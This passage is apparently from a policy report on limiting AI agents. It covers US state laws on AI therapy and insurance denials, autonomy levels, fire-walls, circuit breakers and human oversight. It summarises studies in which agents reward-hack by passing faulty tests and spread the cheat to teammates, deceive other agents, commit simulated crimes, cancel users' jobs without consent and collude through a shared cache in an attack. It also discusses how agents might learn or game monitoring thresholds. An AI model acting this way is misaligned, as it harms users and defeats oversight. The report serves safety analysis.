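The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since August 1, 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also help with scheduling, billing and notes, but a professional who records or transcribes sessions needs the client's written consent before using AI on the notes. The Act sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

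Other states have focused on health insurers, which use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) provides that AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent to evaluate the case must decide, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The law applies to health plans, disability insurers and their contractors. It took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

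In 2025 the Texas Legislature barred utilization review agents, who make these judgments for insurers, from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly," a denial. The rule covers health plans issued or renewed from January 2026. Software may still approve care, do administrative work and look for fraud. Like the county's rule, the Texas rule is stricter about denials than approvals.

Some states use weaker wording. Nebraska prohibits denials based solely on an algorithm, according to the American Medical Association. Arizona's law requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It took effect in July 2026, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (2026). More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven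 laws from 2026 alone, the last of which takes effect in 2028.

The Illinois, California and Texas laws have no end date and no criterion for lifting their bans, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's result supported barring a technology from dangerous sectors until a set date. The lack of any way out is odd in Illinois, where the law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers. A human can qualify by studying and passing exams, but the law gives an AI system no way to qualify, however well it does in trials. A reader could suspect that such laws also exist to protect professionals' jobs, which is a separate reason for slowing automation.

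Evidence on compliance is scarce, partly because most of the laws are new. California's has been in force for almost two years, apparently without a publicised penalty over an AI denial. Insurers may be obeying it, or they may be breaking it without being caught. Regulators in California and Texas can inspect the insurers' systems, but a doctor's signature on a refusal does not show how long she looked at the file.

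### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face proposed a limit on agents' independence that would apply in every sector. The four researchers distinguished five levels of agent by how much the model controls. This report adds the examples from the county.

| Level | What the model controls | In the county office |
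|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises an application for a caseworker |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sorts applications into complete and incomplete |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Chooses which bank records to request |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Checks records and writes to the claimant until the claim is ready |
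| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program to reach a database that nobody connected |

The argument's first premise, which few would dispute, is that each step down the table moves some control from people to the system. The second is that the risk to people grows as they give up control. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and research, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They concluded that small errors can build on one another over many steps, and that actions that seem safe individually can do harm in combination.

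The review explains how harm could grow with autonomy, but it does not measure how often that happens or compare agents' error rates with those of the people they would replace. Harm plausibly tends to grow with autonomy, but it does not always do so. For example, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency takes control from the driver and can be safer as a result.

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that the last level, where an agent writes and runs its own code, is especially dangerous. Such an agent may open security holes that no developer foresaw, and may override human control. At the first four levels, developers choose the code that an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block its messages to outsiders.

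The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is ambiguous. The paper's table counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. That includes ordinary coding agents, even one in a sealed-off virtual machine, where it can write any code but has access to very little. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". This excludes the sealed-off agent but makes the premise almost true by definition, since a system that can go beyond its constraints is obviously hard to constrain. Agents at the fourth level can also be dangerous. In the paper's own example, an agent that drains its user's bank account needs access to the account but no new code, so permissions may matter as much as the level of autonomy.

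The last premise is that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against these risks. Yet the same review lists possible gains in assistance, efficiency and relevance as autonomy increases. Mitchell and colleagues need to show that agents under some human control can deliver nearly all of those gains, and they don't. They discuss people who want more autonomy, some of whom hope that highly general AI would help solve climate change and hunger, and reply that even such AI should remain under some human control.

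As historical support, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a very good reason to keep a person between a warning and a launch, but a weaker reason to single out agents that write code, because the same precaution would make sense with even the simplest software.

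These objections do not defeat a narrower rule that no agent should be able to change its own permissions or disable the means of stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues want some human control to be permanent. Companies' own restraint has been much less durable. Mitchell and colleagues noted in February 2025 that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, but by September 2026 Meta was offering one to consumers.

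### Measuring agency and setting a ceiling

The five levels depend on how developers have built an agent. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead take a reading from inside the language model and let regulators cap it. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could still have little of it, and they propose three dimensions as a starting point:

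- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, by trying other strategies.

Boddy and Joseph describe an "agency slider", a controller that would automatically adjust a trait such as how independently a model acts. Engineers would put the model through scenarios that involve more or less independence and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They would use these to train a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a reading. A second probe would supply a direction, v, in which independence increases. Changing the activations from h to h +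 αv should make the model act more independently if α is positive and less if it is negative. The controller would adjust α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1.

If the county sets the independence slider to −0.5 and the reading is 0.2, the controller pushes the activations back along v until the reading falls to −0.5. If the method works, the agent now asks a caseworker whether to count last summer's overtime, where before it would have guessed.

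Regulators could use such readings to require tests before release, set different ceilings for different industries, and forbid any agent above an absolute maximum. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings. Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and independence for agents in critical infrastructure, but high persistence so that they remain reliable. A numerical ceiling would also suit a temporary limit, because regulators could raise it gradually as evidence came in.

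Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and say that their approach needs testing. It adapts an earlier dashboard for reading and adjusting a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. A model may well store a guess about someone's age in a form that a probe can read, but persistence is a pattern over many steps and depends partly on the software around the model. For example, a program that restarts the model after every failure makes the agent more persistent without changing the model.

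The three dimensions also leave out what Chan and colleagues called directness of impact. An agent with low readings on all three can still do a lot of damage if it can move money without asking. Boddy and Joseph argue that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. That would help against a deceptive model, but less against a company that trained its model to produce low readings without changing what the agent did. The first ceilings would be guesses, since nobody knows how much harm a given reading corresponds to.

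### Three hard cases

Suppose a county lets its agent draft letters but allows only a caseworker to send them. The county can easily enforce this limit by giving the agent no access to the mail system, which prevents the agent from sending a thousand wrong letters overnight. The limit does less to catch errors in individual letters, since a busy caseworker may send a draft without checking it.

The Illinois law allows AI to draft a message about a client's appointment. But it permits AI to assist only with tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, which under the law includes reassurance. So a therapist probably can't have AI draft a comforting message to a client, even if she rewrites it and sends it herself. She can have AI draft the client's whole treatment plan, provided she approves it, though it is hard to see why a comforting message is more dangerous than a treatment plan.

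An agent that only recommends has no formal power, but it in effect decides the claims if caseworkers accept every recommendation. A committee draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have stopped reviewers from using automated systems to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial, or to assist in making one. The final law drops those words and forbids only using the systems to make a denial "wholly or partly". An insurer could argue that the legislature deliberately left recommendations alone, but a patient could answer that a recommendation doctors always follow is at least part of the decision. Nebraska's "sole basis" rule is easier to satisfy, because an insurer can point to a doctor's brief look at the file as a second basis.

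Caseworkers who nearly always agree with the agent may still be making their own decisions, because the agent may usually be right. The county could test this by planting 50 wrong refusals among 1,000 recommendations, and correcting any that caseworkers missed before claimants heard of them. Catching 45 would show that the caseworkers were still deciding. If they caught only two, the agent would be making the decisions, and a rule against automated refusals would have failed even though a person had signed every refusal.

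A general-purpose agent can cross several legal categories within one task. A woman in Illinois might ask her personal agent for help with panic attacks. The agent could talk her through one, find her a therapist, book an appointment and, if her insurer refuses to pay, write the appeal. The first step looks like therapy, and the next two are administrative tasks. The appeal involves a coverage decision, but the laws on coverage bind insurers and their reviewers, not patients. To apply the therapy law, someone has to separate the first step from the rest of the conversation.

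The European Union has dealt with general-purpose systems in two ways. The ban on inferring emotions at work covers both supplying a system for that purpose and using a system that way. If an employer asks a general assistant to rate how stressed its staff sound on calls, the employer breaks the rule, but the assistant's vendor may not. Under the 2026 ban on sexual images, a vendor breaks the rule if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has no adequate safeguards against them, whatever it designed the system for. The second approach suits general-purpose agents better, although lawyers will dispute what "reasonably foreseeable" and "adequate" mean.

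### Arbitrary lines and new labels

Critics can object that all such limits are arbitrary, since nobody can explain why an agent may pay out $900 but not $950, and that companies can easily evade them by relabeling their software. In Illinois, a company barred from selling an AI therapist might sell the same product as a self-help resource, which the law exempts if it does not "purport" to offer therapy. The state could still object, because the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health. A Texas insurer might also present its claim-denial software as fraud detection.

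Defenders of a crude limit can reply that inspectors can check it. An auditor can search a month of payments for anything over $900 in about a minute. If the rule instead said that the agent must not unfairly burden casual workers, she would need a year of data and a definition of "unfairly". The exact figure also matters less than it seems. Although the county can't justify choosing $900 over $950, it can easily justify choosing $900 over $90,000.

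This reply is convincing for payments, passwords and outgoing messages, because computers record them, but much less so for words such as "therapy" and "manipulative". Even the outright bans in Article 5 require case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Crude rules also forbid some useful things. An AI therapist would be unlawful in Illinois even if it helped people who could not find a human one.

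Agents make evasion more likely because they may look for ways around whatever blocks their goal. If the county capped each payment instead of each claimant's monthly total, the agent might settle a $1,500 claim with two payments of $750. A monthly cap would prevent this. The county should also build the cap into the payment system, where the agent can't change it, rather than rely on the agent's instructions.

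## Fire-walls that stop failures from spreading

A cap in the payment system restricts what the county's agent can do, while a fire-wall restricts only what passes from the agent's system to others. If the agent wrongly marked 300 claimants as fraudsters, a fire-wall would keep the marks from reaching the child support office, though it wouldn't prevent the marking, as a scope limit could. With a fire-wall, the county doesn't have to guess in advance what the agent will get wrong, because the same barrier also holds back a wrong address or a miscalculated income.

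### Five kinds of barrier

The simplest barrier is a separate network. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping markets of AI agents apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways.

A capped budget limits how much money can leave one side. The county could pay housing claims from an account that holds $3 million a month, so an agent that overpaid everyone would empty that account but not the one for child support. A separate currency goes further by having agents pay one another in tokens, which their owners can turn into dollars only at a controlled exchange.

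The county can also split a job between organisations. The housing office's agent would decide each claim, and the treasurer's office would pay it using different software. *Distributional AGI Safety* applies the same idea to agents with different tools. An agent that runs code could call an agent that fetches data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

Some channels can be reserved for people. If claimants' personal AI agents filed 10,000 appeals overnight, a desk that served only humans would still work. Online, restricting a channel to humans requires proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to one real human, for instance through an iris scan.

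A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the channel open.

A barrier that only slows errors can be nearly as good as one that blocks them. If the link to child support passes at most 20 fraud marks a day and a clerk notices the fault after three days, 60 families lose their payments instead of 300. The maximum number of wrong marks that can get through is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. The county can reduce this number by lowering the cap or checking more often, and checking more often doesn't delay correct marks.

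### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of permeability. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, which is different from a regulatory sandbox. It classifies these economies by origin (built on purpose or arising as people adopt agents) and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. The examples in this table are illustrations.

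| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Built on purpose | A test market where agents trade with play money | A licensed market where agents buy real goods |
| Arises by itself | Agents deal mostly with other agents because dealing with people is impractical | Millions of personal agents haggle, book and pay on the ordinary internet |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the bottom right-hand case unless somebody acts. Agents would then take part in the human economy, and a crash among them could spread to everyone else. Consumer agents such as Muse already spend their users' real money, which is a step in that direction.

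It makes sense to concentrate on permeability because people can control it in advance, by deciding which channels to open and how much may pass through them. They often can't check each decision agents make in time, since agents can make thousands in an instant. How a market began matters less once it exists, because people can add barriers later even to a market that nobody planned.

Tomašev and colleagues call permeability controllable, but add that no single actor controls it. If the county refused to let its agent deal with landlords' agents, but the landlords, the banks and the neighboring counties all connected theirs, a crash among those agents would still reach the county through rents and bank accounts. Each party that connects gains from doing so but bears only part of the risk. Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early for the same reason. A fire-wall around a whole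 market therefore needs an agreement or a regulator.

A separate currency would slow the spread of a crash, but only if conversion between tokens and dollars stays limited. When anyone can convert them freely, people will treat tokens as savings, and a collapse in their value will hurt them directly. The fire-wall also protects less as more business moves into the separate market. If agents handled 2% of a city's rentals in that market, a week's breakdown would be a nuisance, but at 60% tenants would have few other places to look. *Virtual Agent Economies* offers no way to measure permeability, the degree to which the separate market is connected to the rest of the economy, so regulators could not yet set a limit on it as they can on payments.

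### Circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* is about a possible future in which many limited agents, working together, reach general intelligence that none has alone. Its circuit breakers would also suit simpler systems. They would work as follows:

1. Software continuously measures signs of trouble, such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
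2. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the first response is local. The system raises fees or limits the number of requests for the agents or the part of the market involved.
3. At the highest tier, the system pauses all non-essential agent activity.
4. Any halt automatically sends the problem for analysis.
5. Full operation resumes after the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

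Suppose the county's agent normally marks ten claimants a day as fraudsters. At 30 marks in a day, the breaker could slow the agent to one mark an hour. At 100, it could stop everything except payments that the office has already approved. Those payments must continue because stopping rent money would harm the people the breaker is meant to protect.

Tomašev and colleagues give no values for the thresholds and have not tested the scheme. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results.

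### Trading halts in stock markets

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from a report by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), as quoted by TraderPlanet.

They traced the crash to one investor's selling program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program had to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Its own sales could therefore raise the volume and make it sell faster. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast trading programs then passed contracts back and forth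 until volume doubled, it would sell 1,800, even though no more people wanted to own them.

At 2:45:28 p.m., a safety feature at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover, while the original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause seems to have helped by giving other traders a moment to look, even though it didn't remove the cause. But this happened only once, so nobody can be sure that prices wouldn't have recovered anyway.

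The pause applied only to the futures and did not protect the market for individual stocks, where buyers were disappearing at about the same time. More than 20,000 trades in those stocks went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments before.

Regulators acted on the flash crash of May 6, 2010 before they had fully explained it. On May 20 the SEC's chair testified that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for single stocks while it was still investigating the crash. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The final findings came out only on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Regulators can justify this kind of halt before they understand a failure, because it stops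 prices from running away whatever the cause.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market reached both thresholds on January 4, the rule's first trading day, and again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

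The likely reason is what economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt want to sell before it starts, and if many do, their selling triggers it. After China's first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell quickly. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of stocks that had reached their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. The pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide breaker's threshold.

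*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices reach a threshold, to the same market without one. With the breaker, volatility and trading rose sharply as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether it mostly stops irrational speculation or mostly stops people from trading to share risk.

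These results fit the two episodes fairly well. The 2010 crash was largely a malfunction, and a pause let people notice that prices made no sense. When investors have real reasons to sell, a pause leaves those reasons in place and also makes them fear being locked in. Hui Chen raised this point about US trading halts in an interview with MIT Sloan, asking whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a major fundamental shock.

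Basing a halt on volatility instead of the price level may weaken its side effects, as it does in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes withholding details of the monitoring from agents so that they can't exploit it, which might also weaken the magnet effect. But agents could learn a threshold by triggering it, and a claimant whose payment stops can reasonably expect to be told why.

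The magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell as a trading halt nears, may not apply to agents, since they have no savings to protect. But an agent that has to clear 4,000 claims by Friday and has learned that a halt is near might similarly rush its decisions to finish them before the halt.

### How failures spread between AI agents

Until recently there was little evidence on whether failures spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

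Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing it. Agents can still learn how to cheat from rejected code, so the obvious fire-wall is to remove it from the record instead of just labeling it.

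Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents warned their neighbors about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

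Giving the next task to a fresh agent is an easy safeguard that seems to work well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. The county could similarly start a new agent for each batch of claims, so that a bad habit from one batch is less likely to carry over to the next.

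But agents can fail in the same way without the failure having spread between them. One sentence in the instructions, saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, led 30 of 68 agents to cheat while working alone with an empty record. A fire-wall between agents can't stop a fault that is in every agent's instructions. The experiments also covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

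Dividing the work can itself cause failures. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent worked alone, or a manager divided the job among eight coders who could not message one another. All members of a team ran the same model.

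With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A team's safety on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its safety on another.

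In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to try to fix it. Peer review and group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent authorized to change any file. So if the county separates functions, a person or agent must be able to see and act on both sides. This creates an opening in the fire-wall, but without it, each office may assume that the other is checking.

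*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is relevant to whether a fire-wall should stop agents from talking to one another. It tested agents that served different users but shared a resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared teams of agents with a single coordinator that acted for everyone.

Cutting off communication between agents can help or do great damage, depending on what else they share. In one setting, agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. In a clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, agents running the same model did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (about 70%), although they could still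 read shared patient notes.

Blocking an action worked better. In a third setting, agents acting as personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and often checked out before reading a message about what another user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns respected the other user's request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

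Separate budgets might also have stopped agents running GPT and Qwen models from canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, which they did about four to seven times per run in the computing task. Fixed shares would rule that out but would leave computing power idle whenever a user with a large share had little to run.

### Filters between agents

A filter leaves a channel open but checks each message or action that passes through it. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that scheduled meetings for professors and students. One agent falsely told another that a meeting in its calendar was canceled. When all the agents ran GPT-5.4, the trick succeeded every time.

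Chugh and colleagues propose a "personal firewall" for each user's agent. It would first check a message's form, for instance that the reply to a meeting proposal is either an acceptance or a counter-proposal. A separate language model, kept apart from the agent's own work, would then check whether the sender had the authority to make the claim. For example, a student's agent may say when the student is free but may not cancel the professor's other appointments. Chugh and colleagues have not tested the firewall and concede that it would delay every message.

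It would also miss harms that no single message reveals. In another of their experiments, several students' agents each asked when the professor was free on one weekday, and an adversary combined the answers into a calendar for the week. Each request looked innocent, so a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect the scheme. Limiting how much of the calendar the professor's agent can share in a week could make it harder.

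A filter on actions can be stricter. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town 79 times with ten agents, all using a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In some runs, a rule checked every action before it took effect and refused any crime. In eight runs under the strict rule, it refused 124 attempts and no crime took place.

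That result is nearly true by definition, since a refused action can't happen, so the comparison with punishment is more informative. In one study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. One agent, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Across the study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. For agents like this one, blocking an action seems much safer than punishing it afterward.

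Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, the host, run the fire-wall. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when it cheated, its own agents committed 71. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. In other runs, each organisation kept a copy of the record and checked the others' actions itself, and the same cheating had no effect. If the vendor of the county's agent also ran the gateway to child support, the county would have a similar reason to run its own checks.

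These results call for some caution because the researchers designed the record system they tested. They published every run and registered their plans in advance, but they scripted the host's cheating and gave the agents no way to attack the record. They also found that blocking one action can push agents towards another. In a run with a quota for each crime, agents used up their intimidation quota and moved on to punching.

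### Useful systems leak

If nothing could leave the housing office, its agent could not harm anyone outside, but it could not pay anyone either. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed sandbox "would be useless". *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this tension the leakage problem. A market of agents is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel it uses to do so can also let a failure out. The volume of what passes through may overwhelm the people who check it.

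This objection rules out a perfect fire-wall, but the county doesn't need one. It can't do without the channel that pays landlords, but it would lose very little by closing the instant link to debt collection, which may save a clerk an hour a week and could ruin hundreds of people in a night. Even strict designs can leave an agent quite useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted data from changing what an agent does. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without any defense.

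Unknown channels are harder to control. During an OpenAI security test in 2026, agents communicated through a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software that nobody had intended for that use. Most of the agents active there took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The test was run with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. But it shows that a list of approved channels is not enough if agents can write to anything that other agents read. A county would need to look for shared folders and logs as well as network links.

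### The same model on both sides

Fire-walls stop failures that spread from one system to another, but not failures that arise separately in systems using the same model. If two counties use the same model and it misreads a certain kind of payslip, both will refuse the same kind of claimant at the same time, even if no data passes between them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research by Anthropic which found that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so one poor decision tends to be repeated across many of them.

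A shared model also weakens checks. Suppose the agent gets 200 of 4,000 claims wrong, and a second agent at the treasurer's office misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20 errors get through, but nearly all 200 could if both agents run the same model and misread the same payslips. *Distributional AGI Safety* states that its layers of defense are robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, reviewers that ran the same model as the coders did not reliably restore safety, but the experiments didn't include reviewers that ran a different model.

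Using different models might help. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A few such agents might stop cheating from spreading through a network. But Vaid also cites work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model is safer may depend on the task and the version. The county would have to test the pair of models it planned to use.

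Some checks don't need a second model. An ordinary program at the treasurer's office can reject any payment that takes a claimant above $900 a month. Because the program doesn't read payslips, it won't repeat the agent's misreadings, but it also can't tell that a payment of $600 should have been $800.

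## Required human oversight

A caseworker who reads the payslips can catch underpayments that the program at the treasurer's office would let through. Lawmakers rely on this ability when they require human oversight, and some AI companies' codes of conduct now also put human control first. How often she catches underpayments depends on when she sees the claim, how long she has to review it and what happens to her if she disagrees with the agent.

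### Four forms of oversight

With approval before each action, nothing takes effect until a person agrees, so the caseworker signs every refusal before the letter goes out. With monitoring, the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as a supervisor might if refusals doubled in a morning. Review on appeal happens only when a claimant complains. In an audit by sample, someone checks a random selection of finished cases to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

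Researchers often describe the overseer's position instead. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Appeals don't fit this scheme well, because the claimant starts them.

Only having a person approve each refusal beforehand can stop the first wrong one. Monitoring detects patterns and will probably miss a single bad decision. Appeals help only people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do it. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 families and a quarter appeal, at least 150 stay refused. An audit comes too late for the families whose cases it samples and does not directly help the rest.

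But audits are better than appeals for judging when a temporary limit can end. The county's exit criterion required the agent to wrongly refuse no more claimants than caseworkers do. Counting successful appeals would understate the agent's errors by an unknown amount. Auditing a random sample gives a fair estimate, provided the auditors can recognise errors.

### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It treats time as a separate requirement. In practice, having intentions that fit the role comes down to having a reason to disagree with the system.

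Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change its decisions, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

Reviewers also need an incentive to disagree with the agent when it is wrong, and this need is the easiest to overlook. A caseworker may have the whole file, an hour to read it and the legal power to overrule the agent, but agreeing may take one click while disagreeing takes a page of explanation and a talk with her manager. She may also be blamed if she overrules a correct decision, while the software is blamed if she approves a wrong one.

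The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the person it replaced to check that it is working properly. Even a well-supported overseer faces this problem, though it is less serious when checking the work is easier than doing it. Almost anyone can confirm that an agent copied a bank balance correctly, but judging whether it correctly predicted that a family will become homeless is at least as hard as making the prediction.

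### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

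- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

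None of these requirements applies yet. The 2026 amendments set a new date of December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An online edition of *Article 14* gives August 2, 2028 for systems under Annex I, which are mostly parts of products covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A vendor could add an override button and a warning about automation bias, and the office could still give each caseworker only forty seconds per file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce.

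Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By the same reasoning, if a benefits office nearly always refused claimants who scored under 40, the score could count as the decision even though a caseworker signed the letter. How strongly the decision must draw on the score is still open to argument.

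### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes one way to measure this bias. People give their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and researchers count how often they then switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

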